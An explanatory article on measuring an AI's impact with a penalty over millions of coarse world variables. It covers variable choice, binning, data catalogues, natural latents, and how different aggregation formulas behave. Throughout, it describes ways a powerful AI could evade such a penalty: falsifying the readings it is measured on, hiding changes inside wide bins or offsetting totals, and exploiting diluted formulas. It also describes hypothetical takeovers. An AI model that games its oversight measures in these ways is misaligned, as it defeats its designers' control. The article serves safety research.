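# Measuring an AI's impact by tracking a large set of coarse world variables

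## What the proposal is and where it came from

An impact penalty is a part of an AI's objective that lowers its score when it changes the world more than its task requires. One proposal is to describe the world with a very large number of coarse variables, which are broad, measurable quantities that ignore fine detail, such as a country's GDP, its population or the air pressure over a city. The penalty then lowers the AI's score for shifting those variables away from where they would have been without the AI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in a 2012 blog post. He and his colleague Benjamin Levinstein set it out more formally in a paper dated 2015 that appeared online in 2017.

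*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes how ordinary instructions can become dangerous when given to a very powerful AI. Its examples are making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account, and curing a person's cancer. A weak AI would do roughly what its owners had in mind, by improving a production line or sorting messages. A very powerful one could instead seize the Earth's resources for paperclip factories and then start on the other planets, shut down the internet to end the spam, or kill the patient to destroy every cancer cell in her body. Nothing in the instructions rules this out, and the paperclip goal, read naively, requires the takeover, because more resources mean more paperclips.

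The usual fix is to add safety clauses to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone and not reducing their happiness or sense of liberty. The list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, gives two reasons to doubt that the list could ever be complete. First, which changes count as bad depends on human values, which are complicated and hard to write down. Second, the list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, so if an AI later gains the power to affect something new, no rule will cover it.

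A low-impact agent is an AI built to do its task while changing little else. If it is told to paint all cars pink, it should not release self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is painted. That replication would be a very large side effect, meaning a change the AI causes that is not part of its task. If the AI avoids large side effects in general, its designers don't need to think of nanomachines beforehand. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the similar example of finding a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They warn that naive attempts to write such a goal formally usually reward unintended behaviour.

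### An objective with a penalty in it

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's whole objective as

U = u − μR

The task utility u measures how well the AI does its assigned job. The impact penalty R grows as the world departs from what it would have been without the AI. The penalty weight μ sets how much R counts against u. An AI that maximises U picks the plan with the highest task utility after subtracting μR.

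The task utility must have a ceiling that the AI can easily get close to. In the running example from Armstrong's 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a paperclip maker's utility rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Suppose a thousand clips score 1. An AI with free use of a factory can be almost sure of making them by ordinary means, so it might expect a score of 0.999. Seizing the world's steel supply to guard against every mishap might raise that to 0.99999. (The expected scores are invented for illustration.) Taking over therefore gains less than a thousandth of a point, which a small penalty outweighs. Without the ceiling, the AI could fill the planet with factories and make trillions of clips, and enough clips would outweigh any fixed penalty.

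Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Armstrong thanked for help with the post, pointed out a further consequence in the comments. The AI can always do nothing. If u runs from 0 to 1 and an idle AI has no impact, doing nothing scores 0. A maximiser will not choose a plan that scores less than that, so it will never accept an expected penalty μR greater than 1. The designers must still make sure that every disaster has an expected penalty above that limit.

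R therefore should not level off early, because a plan that had already reached the maximum would then incur no further penalty for more damage. Armstrong and Levinstein set no upper limit on R in their general scheme. The formula they offer, however, is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty can be large only if μ is large.

### The world in which the AI stays off

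An AI's impact is measured against a baseline, which is the world used for comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turns on. To make that world well defined, they have the AI's start signal travel along a wire that passes through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Informally, the AI has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

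The wire makes the counterfactual easier to work out because it only requires supposing that one signal failed at a known place and time. Supposing instead that nobody had wanted to build the AI would require imagining a different history with different people in it. Armstrong acknowledged that the AI still needs a good enough picture of the world to locate X, but he thought this was much simpler than the difficulties of other ways to define a counterfactual.

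The probability of an outcome given ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X was, so designers who want to use their AI can make the chance of failure as small as they like. In a follow-up post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), X is instead decided by a fair coin flip at the thirty-minute mark, and the comparison works the same way.

If the signal failed, the operators would wonder what had gone wrong and would probably try the switch again, so the baseline world might soon contain a running AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein only point to other techniques for handling this. They deal more directly with how people behave differently when they can see that the AI is running, whatever it does. They propose sealing the AI in a box that hides whether it is on, so that any visible difference between X and ¬X comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. Most other proposals for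 boxing an AI aim to stop it from acting.

The penalty compares two forecasts, one with the AI on and one with it off. Suppose that on the morning of a very close election, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. It serves him apricots instead of biscuits, partly because of this he votes for Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The consequence is large, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to call the breakfast high impact, because many trivial things could have swung such a close election. Their penalty therefore depends on what could have been predicted beforehand. If Alice's chances looked the same with the AI on as with it off, her victory does not count against the AI.

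### From exact worlds to cells

The most direct way to compare the two forecasts is to take the difference between each possible world's probability given X and its probability given ¬X, where each world w is specified down to the last particle. R is the sum of these differences over all worlds.

Counting altered particles would not distinguish making a thousand paperclips from conquering a planet, because every act disturbs particles and the disturbance spreads. Armstrong's example is that if a plant in his back garden had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. At that level of detail, no two actions lead to the same world, however trivial they are.

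There is also a logical obstacle. An exact world that contains the running AI has probability zero given ¬X, and one that does not contain it has probability zero given X. The worlds with the AI therefore contribute 1 to the sum and the worlds without it contribute another 1, so the total is 2 whatever the AI does. Neither of the founding texts carries out this calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein show that Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is infinite here, so it does no better. A penalty that is the same for every plan cannot affect which plan the AI chooses, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty. Arbital lists this failure for any impact measure that every action pushes to its maximum.

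Coarse graining fixes this problem by treating possible worlds as the same when they agree on every variable in the variable set, the full list of coarse variables that a given penalty tracks. For any world w, the values of those variables form a list of numbers called the world vector, V_w. Two worlds v and w are equivalent exactly when V_v = V_w, and each group of equivalent worlds is called a cell. Continuous quantities need rounding first, because otherwise hardly any two worlds would agree.

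An example with three variables and made-up numbers is enough to show the mechanism. The variables are the noon air pressure in Dhaka to the nearest hectopascal, the closing level of the Shanghai stock exchange to the nearest 50 points, and a county's daily electricity use to the nearest gigawatt-hour.

| World | Dhaka pressure | Shanghai close | County electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| v: the AI stays off | 1008 | 3300 | 41 |
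| w: the AI makes a thousand paperclips | 1008 | 3300 | 41 |
| z: the AI corners the steel market | 1008 | 2900 | 55 |

Worlds v and w differ in the position of nearly every particle, and one of them contains a running AI, but their vectors match, so they are in the same cell. The electricity used to make the paperclips is too little to change the rounded values. World z is in a different cell, and would be even if only one of its three numbers differed.

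We can meaningfully ask how likely the cell (1008, 3300, 41) is if the AI comes on and how likely it is if the AI does not, which we could not do for exact worlds. If both probabilities are 2%, the AI's presence has made no difference to that cell. If the AI is planning to corner the steel market, the first probability might fall to 0.1% while the second stays at 2%, and R rises with the gap. The designers want P(V_w|X) to be close to P(V_w|¬X) for every w, where P(V_w|X) is the probability, given X, that the variables take the values they have in w.

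The variables serve only to define the cells, so nobody has to measure them. The AI makes its own best estimate of R from what it knows about the world. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable has ten possible values, three variables give a thousand cells and eighty give 10^80, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

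### How the proposal developed

In his 2012 post, Armstrong likened his method to a "proxy measure of human survival" from *Thinking inside the box*, an earlier article he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom about oracle AIs, which only answer questions. Survival is something people obviously care about, but the post's list of variables is much less selective. Under the heading "Twenty (million) questions", Armstrong suggested the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses, the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries, and the number of lolcats (captioned pictures of cats) that people view each minute.

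The post described two AIs. A "master" takes a single action, writing the source code for a "disciple" that will act in the world, and the random event determines whether the code arrives or is erased. Because the penalty applies to the master, the master has a reason to design a disciple that makes its few paperclips and stops. Armstrong presented the idea as tentative, calling it "by no means a fool-proof method", and asked readers whether they knew of mathematics that could make it rigorous. According to Arbital's entry, critics mostly rejected his early suggestions, though even that was progress.

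In the later paper with Levinstein, the heading was "Twenty billion questions", and the proposal involved one AI instead of two. The example variables were now the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the average brightness of nights at the South Pole. Armstrong and Levinstein thought designers would need "millions if not billions" of such variables to constrain a superintelligent AI with confidence. Coarse graining is one of several definitions of impact in the paper. Another measures how much difference it makes to a large collection of utility functions whether X happened, and a third is based on how hard it would be, some decades later, to detect that the AI had ever run. Armstrong introduced the paper as a write-up of his various ideas in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017).

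The clearest later restatement comes from Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review that divides the problem of low impact into three: choosing a baseline, choosing a measure of impact, and giving the AI a model of the world good enough to predict both. They put the twenty billion questions into the notation of reinforcement learning, in which the world is always in some state s and each action moves it to another. A feature function φᵢ takes a state and returns one number, for instance the air pressure in Dhaka. With N such functions, every state has a feature vector Φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φ_N(s)), and the baseline state sᵇ has one too. Impact is then D(Φ(s), Φ(sᵇ)), where D is some measure of how far apart the two vectors are. Their example of a suitable D is

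D = E[ maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(sᵇ)| ]

The formula takes the largest distance any variable has moved from its baseline value and averages it over everything the AI is uncertain about (E stands for the average, or expected value).

Cells record whether two worlds differ, but not by how much. Two worlds in which the Shanghai stock index closes 50 points apart belong to different cells, and so do two worlds of which only one still has a stock exchange. The feature vector keeps the size of the difference, so a small shift can carry a smaller penalty than a large one. The formula also leaves the choice of baseline open. The baseline can be Armstrong and Levinstein's world without the AI, the world as it was when the AI started, or a world in which the AI stops acting from now on.

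Both versions are meant to work because the variables are many and varied. To avoid the penalty, a plan that gives the AI great power would have to leave every variable roughly unchanged at once, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the difficulty of finding such a plan to grow fairly rapidly as the list lengthens. Nobody would have to decide which variables matter to people. The list could include the speed of Io's rotation, which hardly anyone cares about, because an AI that was remaking the solar system might well disturb it. Such a penalty would be value-neutral, meaning that its definition uses no information about what people want or care about, but Naiff and Goel doubt that any useful measure of impact can do without that information.

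Building the penalty would start with choosing the variables. The designers would then have to combine millions of separate changes into one number and work out how many variables are enough to constrain a powerful AI. After that, they would look for harmful plans that leave every variable unchanged, and test the penalty on systems that can safely fail. Whether tracking many variables can substitute for knowing what people value depends on the results of these steps.

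## Choosing the variables

Armstrong and Levinstein give designers two rules for choosing coarse variables. The set should be as broad and diverse as possible, so that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. It should also leave out anything too directly connected with whether the AI is on. They say much less about what a phrase like "the air pressure in Dhaka" refers to, how finely to round the value, or where to find millions more such variables. Designers would have to settle these questions before they could compute a penalty.

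### Breadth and timing

Armstrong and Levinstein's four example variables are far apart because a kind of expansion that doesn't affect one may affect another. An AI that grew powerful through trading would probably disturb the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If it covered continents with factories, the heat and dust would change the air pressure in Dhaka and perhaps the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole. If it mined the moons of Jupiter, Io's rotation might change.

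However, an AI could affect three of the four variables only through physical engineering on an enormous scale. An AI that took over companies and ministries but had no interest in the atmosphere or the outer planets would change the Shanghai figures at most. A long, varied list with these proportions would still cover human affairs thinly.

Designers also have reason to prefer variables that would change early, while the AI is still acquiring what it needs. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked, so the penalty has to take effect before the AI starts making sweeping changes. The price of steel, the demand for electricity and the amount of computing capacity people rent are better candidates in this respect than the rotation of a moon.

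Every variable also needs a date. "The air pressure in Dhaka" is thousands of variables, one for each hour the designers care about. A variable with a distant date can still affect the AI's choices now, because the penalty compares forecasts. An AI that plans to break up Io for raw materials next century already expects Io's rotation speed in 2150 to be different, so the plan incurs a penalty today. But this variable doesn't discourage the AI from taking over the Earth if it can do so without changing Io's rotation.

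### Variables that detect the AI itself

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI's own electricity consumption as an example of a variable to exclude. It is zero if the AI stays off and positive if it runs, whatever the AI does. If it were included, no cell would be possible both with the AI on and with it off, so the comparison would fail as it does for exact worlds, even if the other billion variables were well chosen.

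A penalty based on the largest change in any variable, like the one Naiff and Goel suggest, would fail differently. If the AI's electricity use always changed by some fixed amount, the penalty would never be lower than that amount, and any harm that changed the other variables by less would not increase it.

Naiff and Goel state the requirement more generally: the variables should not change merely because a low-impact AI exists. This rules out many variables besides the electricity meter reading, such as the temperature of the server room, the wages of the technicians and the number of news stories about the AI. All of these differ between the worlds with and without the AI before it makes any decisions. Sealing the AI in a box that hides whether it is running would help with the news stories, but running it would still heat the server room.

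Armstrong and Levinstein would allow a larger total, such as the electricity consumption of the entire county, provided that the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from the noise. That depends on the size of the AI. Suppose a county uses about 41 gigawatt-hours a day, and the designers round the figure to the nearest gigawatt-hour. A computer that draws one megawatt uses 0.024 gigawatt-hours a day, enough to change the rounded figure about one day in forty. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses 2.4 gigawatt-hours a day and changes the rounded figure every day. For the data centre, the designers would have to track the whole country's consumption instead. If the country uses 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day and they round to the nearest 100, the data centre changes the rounded figure only about one day in forty.

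The wider rounding can also hide harmful changes. On a day when national consumption would have fallen in the middle of a bin, the AI could take almost 50 gigawatt-hours more without changing the rounded figure. That is about two gigawatts of continuous power, or twenty more data centres of the same size. It could not do this every day unnoticed, because its forecasts would show higher bins becoming more likely. Still, rounding a variable coarsely enough to hide the AI's normal operation also hides other changes of the same size.

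### States of the world and readings on a wire

"The Shanghai closing figure" can mean the prices at which people actually traded, or a reading, such as the signal that arrives on a particular wire. Armstrong and Levinstein accept the reading as a variable. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry blank signals or noise, but this would still distinguish worlds where an exchange is transmitting from worlds where none is, in the same way whether or not the AI had started.

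This would save the designers a great deal of work, because they would not have to teach the AI what a stock exchange is. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that a slightly wrong coarse variable does little damage, because it is only one of a great many constraints and the others remain. A slightly wrong definition of "happiness" in an AI's goal, by contrast, can be disastrous, since the AI will pursue whatever the designers wrote.

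Their argument covers careless definitions better than deliberate tampering. An AI that controls the wire can keep the reading at its baseline level even while it changes the actual trading. Armstrong had raised this problem himself in 2012. He thought an AI could in theory take over the cosmos with little effect on GDP, but found it more plausible that the AI would preserve the measurement it relied on for GDP. He suggested either estimating each quantity in more varied ways or giving the AI a good enough picture of the world that its beliefs would be about the states themselves.

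Air pressure could easily be estimated in varied ways. A weather station, the barometers in thousands of phones and the altimeters of aircraft landing in Dhaka all respond to the same air, so an AI that wanted to falsify the pressure would have to give them all consistent false readings. Defining the variable as a state is also plausible, since any good model of the atmosphere will contain pressure somewhere, but the designers would have to find it in the AI's model and point to it.

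GDP is more awkward because it is the product of a statistical procedure. The World Bank released national accounts data for 2025 on 1 July 2026 (*WDI Quarterly Update*, 2026). "GDP in 2025" could mean the number in that release, a later revision of it, or the true value of everything the country produced, which nobody observes directly. The publication delay is harmless because the AI only has to forecast the figure, but the ambiguity is more serious because an AI that can choose among these meanings can choose the one its plan affects least. For statistics of this kind, several figures from separate sources, each with a stated date, are probably better variables than the true value.

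### Bins, totals and what they hide

Armstrong and Levinstein ask for a "sensible binning" of continuous variables but do not say how wide the bins, or ranges, should be. In his 2012 post, Armstrong noted that a grouping can err by putting together worlds that people would find very different, or by separating worlds that they would consider virtually identical. Narrower bins reduce the first error and increase the second.

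The bin width also has to suit the size of the quantity. If designers round every country's GDP to the nearest billion dollars, an island economy of $60 million is recorded as zero, and would still be zero if it were completely destroyed. If they use bins 1% wide instead, the island gets a bin of $600,000, but an economy of $30 trillion gets one of $300 billion, so an AI could redirect a lot of money without changing the recorded value.

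More variables make the second of Armstrong's errors harder to avoid. Suppose there are a million independent variables and the AI's harmless work has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing each across the edge of a bin. The chance that at least one crosses is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A single crossing changes the cell, so an AI that did nothing objectionable would still change it more often than not. With a billion variables, the bins would have to be wide enough to make each crossing about a thousand times less likely to keep the same odds.

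Even an exact total can hide a very large change, because gains in one part can cancel losses in another. The table uses invented figures to compare one country's baseline with the result of a hypothetical plan.

| Quantity | Baseline | With the AI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | **50 million** | **50 million** |
| Under 20 | 12 million | 9 million |
| 20 to 64 | 28 million | 34 million |
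| 65 and over | 10 million | 7 million |
| **GDP** | **$500 billion** | **$500 billion** |
| Food and housing | $150 billion | $110 billion |
| Health care and education | $120 billion | $70 billion |
| Machinery and computing | $60 billion | $150 billion |
| Everything else | $170 billion | $170 billion |

A variable set that contains only population and GDP can put two worlds in the same cell even though the second has a quarter fewer children, nearly a third fewer old people, six million more workers, and an economy that has shifted from feeding and treating people to building machines.

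Splitting the totals would expose this plan, and for population the finer figures already exist. The World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators* (2026) describes population data through 2025 with splits by age, sex, and urban or rural location. Five age bands, two sexes and two kinds of location give 20 variables for each country instead of one. These still miss any change that swaps people for others of the same age band and sex in the same kind of place. A further split would catch some of those swaps, but only an exact description of the world would catch them all, and that would be useless for comparison. Designers therefore have to choose how finely to split the variables, and their choice determines which rearrangements the AI can make without adding to its measured impact.

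### Existing catalogues as raw material

Statistical agencies and weather centres already maintain large collections of variables, so nobody would have to invent millions of them from scratch. For human affairs, the World Development Indicators are a good source, with data on growth, education, health, poverty, trade, energy, governance and the environment. The World Bank's pages give different counts of these indicators: 1,400 for 217 economies on the database's home page, over 1,500 for more than 200 countries and territories in a catalogue entry updated in July 2026, and around 1,600 for almost 220 economies in an overview. Even the largest count yields at most 1,600 × 220 = 352,000 values a year, and gaps in the data make the real number smaller.

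FRED-MD, a database that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains for economic research, covers only the United States but has a new value for each series every month. McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, described it as 128 standard series going back to January 1959. The count has since fallen to 126, with 807 monthly observations up to March 2026, according to macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, a documentation page for forecasting software. The 126 series provide 1,512 values a year, but many of them rise and fall together, so they amount to fewer than 126 separate constraints. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page describes how researchers extract common factors from the series for forecasting.

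Weather archives are several orders of magnitude larger. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, reconstructs the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. Its standard grid has a point every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, or 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. Temperature alone therefore has about 38 million values an hour and 922 million a day. Adding humidity and cloud cover brings the daily total to nearly 2.8 billion.

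So in an afternoon anyone can collect the "billions" of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein ask for, but almost all of them would be about weather. If the designers combined one day of ERA5 temperatures with a full year of both economic databases, the economic and social figures would make up about 0.04% of the total.

Weather variables do little harm in such a set, but they also add little. The AI cannot predict how its actions will change the weather, so its weather forecasts stay nearly the same whether it is on or off. Armstrong and Levinstein count this ignorance as an advantage because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. A few hundred weather variables would probably be enough to detect an AI darkening the sky or heating a continent. Billions more would add almost no information about who controls the world's factories, armies or computers.

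Statisticians designed the economic databases to describe growth, prices and living conditions, so the databases contain little about who has access to which computer systems or how much of the world's software a single program has written. Statisticians also select data for reasons that do not apply to an impact penalty. The *WDI Monitor*, a tool for reviewing the World Bank's indicators, scores each one on its coverage of years and countries, its completeness and how much people use it, and lets reviewers find indicators with no data in the last ten years. An impact penalty could include an indicator with little data or few users, as long as the AI can estimate what its value would be. Complete records would still help the designers check the AI's estimates.

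A set built from published series would need maintenance. According to its log of changes to FRED-MD, the St. Louis Fed replaced four producer-price series in March 2016 because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had discontinued them. Three months later it removed seven series published by the Institute for Supply Management. If a series ends for ordinary reasons, it ends whether or not the AI is on, so the AI isn't penalized, just as with the blank wire from a closed stock exchange. But the variable no longer constrains the AI, and a designer who never checks the list will overestimate how much protection it offers.

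### Natural latents as a principle of choice

Picking variables from catalogues limits the choice to what people happened to record. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more principled basis. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he argued that the impact people care about is on large-scale things, not on the movements of air molecules. A precise theory of which large-scale summaries are natural would therefore give a precise measure of impact.

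Wentworth's candidate for such a summary is the information that remains relevant far away. Most details of any small part of the world are lost in noise as their effects spread, so there is little of this information. For example, the position of a water bottle makes a predictable difference across the room, but the position of one molecule inside it does not. Wentworth reasoned that in a large world most things are far away, so most goals depend mainly on the information that remains relevant at a distance. If this is right, variables that capture this information would track what a wide range of agents care about, without anyone having to list those agents' goals.

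Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version. They consider two or more observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden quantity Λ (a "latent", meaning something that a model uses to explain what it observes). Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ tell nothing more about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
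- **Redundancy:** either part is enough by itself to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It satisfies redundancy because a thermometer in any one region measures the temperature of the whole gas. It satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant region. The speed of a single molecule fails redundancy because it can't be determined from other regions.

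Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow approximate ones. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another thousand flips. The majority side is a very coarse variable, with only two values. One can nearly always infer the first batch's majority from the second batch, and the average remaining uncertainty is only 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a pure guess between the two sides. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. Binned variables in a penalty have the same weakness, becoming unreliable when the underlying quantity is near the edge of a bin rather than well inside it.

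The paper's main result bears on the problem of defining variables as states. Suppose the designers and the AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and the AI's latents fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. If the designers' variable is a natural latent, then the AI's latents must contain enough information to determine it, however differently the AI thinks about the world. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents have this guarantee under these assumptions. Designers who chose natural latents could be confident that the AI's model contained them, but would still have to work to find them there.

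Some of the variables discussed so far meet the two conditions better than others. Air pressure does well, since the pressure in one neighbourhood of Dhaka reveals the pressure in the next. The price of steel probably does too, because any large dealer's quotation is a good guide to the others. Population does badly because no single town reveals how many people live in the country. GDP has a similar problem, as one industry gives only a rough idea of the whole economy. The principle favours physical quantities and market prices over the social totals that are hardest to get from the catalogues in large numbers. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some parts of the world have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

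Information can also travel far in only one direction. In the interview, Wentworth and his host discussed a house with a directional antenna that beams an episode of *The Simpsons*. A cone of air extending from the house contains the whole episode, and the air elsewhere contains none of it. Wentworth accepted that the natural summary is then local to the cone. A designer who kept only the summaries that spread widely would miss a message an AI sent to a single accomplice.

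A summary can also be natural without being important. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth, so that after a billion years the planets' orbits are noticeably different. Orbits are large-scale, durable and predictable, which makes them excellent candidates under Wentworth's criterion. But measured by the mass displaced, the change in orbits would be far larger than the effect of killing every human. This is one reason Naiff and Goel doubt value-neutral measures, and using natural latents does not resolve the problem.

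No one appears to have built a variable set on this principle. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss impact penalties in their paper, and in the interview the connection is only an idea. For now, the most practical use of the principle may be to check which individual variables an AI is likely to understand in the same way as its designers.

### Ten candidates for a paperclip factory

Suppose an AI runs a factory to make a thousand paperclips, and the factory would be idle without the AI. The clips weigh about a gram each, so they need about a kilogram of steel. The table applies the criteria above to ten variables a designer might propose.

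| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by the AI's computers | Drop | It is zero only when the AI is off, so it differs from the baseline under every plan. |
| Paperclips leaving the factory | Drop | A penalty on this would be a penalty on the task. |
| The county's daily electricity use | Change to the country's | The factory and the AI together may be visible in the county's figure. |
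| World price of steel, weekly average | Keep | One kilogram will not move it, but buying up steel for more factories would, and early. |
| Computing capacity rented worldwide | Keep | It would rise if the AI copied itself onto other machines. |
| Shanghai closing figure, read from one wire | Change to several readings | The exchange's feed, brokers' screens and settlement records are harder to falsify together. |
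| The country's total population | Change to splits by age, sex and location | The total can stay constant while the people in it change. |
| The country's annual GDP | Change to monthly output by industry | A shift from food to machinery can leave the total where it was. |
| Noon air pressure in Dhaka | Keep | The factory cannot predictably affect it, though it will detect only very large physical changes. |
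| Rotation speed of Io | Keep | It costs nothing to include and matters only if the AI reaches Jupiter. |

Eight of the ten variables remain in some form, and the changes expand them to 148. The population splits give 20, monthly output for ten industries gives 120 a year, Shanghai has three readings, and the other five have one variable each. Repeating the population and output figures for all 217 economies in the World Bank's database would give just over 30,000. The designers would have to track individual cities, firms and days to reach millions without filling the list with weather data. A list that detailed would start to include the factory's own deliveries and electricity bills, and the designers would again have to decide which of them to exclude.

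## Turning many changes into one penalty

Once designers have chosen a variable set, they need a rule that turns the two probabilities of every cell, with the AI on and with it off, into one number. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest

R = max_w |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

To find R, the AI takes the difference between the two probabilities for each cell and keeps only the largest. If a plan to corner the steel market raised the probability of one cell from 0.1% to 60% and changed every other cell by less, R would be 0.599. Armstrong and Levinstein picture the variables as defining a box in a space with many dimensions. The world without the AI is a point inside the box, the AI has to stay within the walls, and the designers hope that everything inside is safe. Armstrong and Levinstein add that "softer" versions of the formula could also work, but don't give any.

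### What a larger set does to the formula

Armstrong and Levinstein ask for millions or billions of variables, but they don't work out what their formula does with so many. To see the effect, suppose every variable is an independent coin that comes up heads half the time if the AI stays off, and the AI's plan raises the chance of heads to 0.9.

With one coin there are two cells, heads and tails. Each changes by 0.4, so R is 0.4. With three coins, the largest change is in the cell where all three come up heads, which goes from 0.125 to 0.729, so R rises to about 0.6. R then falls as coins are added, to 0.35 with ten coins. With 100 coins, the all-heads cell has a probability of about 0.000027 if the AI is on and practically zero if it is off. No other cell changes by more, so R is about 0.000027.

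Yet the two futures are almost entirely different. There will be about 50 heads without the AI and about 90 with it. Someone who knew only the number of heads could guess that the AI was on whenever there were 73 or more, and would be wrong less than once in 100,000 tries.

R is tiny because the difference between two probabilities can't be greater than the larger of them. When probability is spread over so many cells that none is likely in either forecast, R is small whatever the AI does. R is large if the AI fixes the future exactly. For example, if it forces all 100 coins to come up heads, the all-heads cell has a probability of 1 and R is almost 1. But an AI that changes the future drastically and leaves the details uncertain gets almost no penalty.

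Even an AI that fixes some variables completely can escape the penalty if other variables are uncertain. Suppose it forces ten economic coins to come up heads and leaves 100 weather coins alone. Each cell specifies one pattern of the weather coins, which has a probability of 1 in 2^100, so R is below 10⁻³⁰. Weather readings would make up nearly all of a set taken from existing archives, and with this formula they would hide changes in the other variables.

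Designers could try to compensate with a larger penalty weight μ. For the 100 coins at 0.9, a weight of about 38,000 would bring the penalty back up to 1. For a million coins, the weight would have to be about 10^45,757. The weight would also have to change with the AI's knowledge. Suppose the AI is considering interfering with one of 100 fair coins, and then learns how 20 of the others will land, whether the AI is on or off. The cells that remain possible are now about a million times more likely, so R for the same interference is about a million times larger, and a weight that was right before could now be a million times too strong.

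### Comparing whole forecasts or single variables

One possible repair is to add up the differences for all cells instead of keeping the largest. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, which Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, writes as

TV = ½ Σ |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

with the sum taken over every cell. (The notation here is adapted to cells.) It runs from 0, when the forecasts are identical, to 1, when they have no possible outcome in common. It also equals the largest difference in probability for any group of cells, and this is why it succeeds where the original formula fails. "At least 73 heads" is a group of cells that is very unlikely without the AI and almost certain with it, so the total variation distance for the 100 coins is almost 1. Coins that the AI leaves alone don't dilute it, however many there are.

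The total variation distance (TV) also measures how well an observer could tell whether the AI was on. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that on and off are equally likely, then sees how all the variables turned out and has to guess which it was. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer's best possible chance of being right as ½(1 + TV), which rises from 50% at a distance of 0 to 100% at a distance of 1.

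Unfortunately, an observer with enough variables can detect an AI that has done almost nothing. Suppose the AI raises each coin's chance of heads only from 0.50 to 0.51. The total variation distance is 0.01 with one coin, about 0.08 with 100 and about 0.68 with 10,000. With 10,000 coins, the observer would be right 84% of the time, although no single coin is noticeably different. The formula of Avital and colleagues shows that, for identical coins that start out roughly fair, the distance grows with the size of the shift times the square root of the number of coins, until it gets close to 1. To keep the distance at 0.08 with a billion coins, the AI could change each coin's chance of heads by only about three in a million.

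Once the distance is near its ceiling, it hardly discourages further changes. With 100,000 coins at 0.51 it is already about 0.998, so seizing control of every coin would add only 0.002. An AI that can't run without slightly disturbing thousands of variables would therefore face almost no extra penalty for a much larger change. Designers can't avoid the problem by choosing better independent variables, either. Kontorovich proved that the total variation distance is always at least 0.18 times the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each variable, or at least 0.18 if that square root is more than 1.

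Another fix is to compare the two forecasts for each variable separately and keep the largest change. If the AI moves each coin's chance of heads from 0.50 to 0.90, the result is 0.4 whether there is one coin or a billion. If it moves each chance to 0.51, the result is 0.01, however many coins there are. For independent variables, Kontorovich gives the largest change as a lower bound on the total variation distance and the sum of the changes as an upper bound.

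| Chance of heads, AI off → on | Coins | Original formula for R | Total variation distance | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.90 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 → 0.90 | 100 | 0.000027 | almost 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 → 1.00 | 100 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 → 0.51 | 100 | almost 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 → 0.51 | 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Of the three, only the largest single change stays the same when the set grows, and Naiff and Goel also base their formula on the variable that moves furthest. However, a penalty based on the largest change doesn't depend on how many variables move. Once the AI has pushed one coin to 0.9, it can push all the others to 0.9 without any further penalty.

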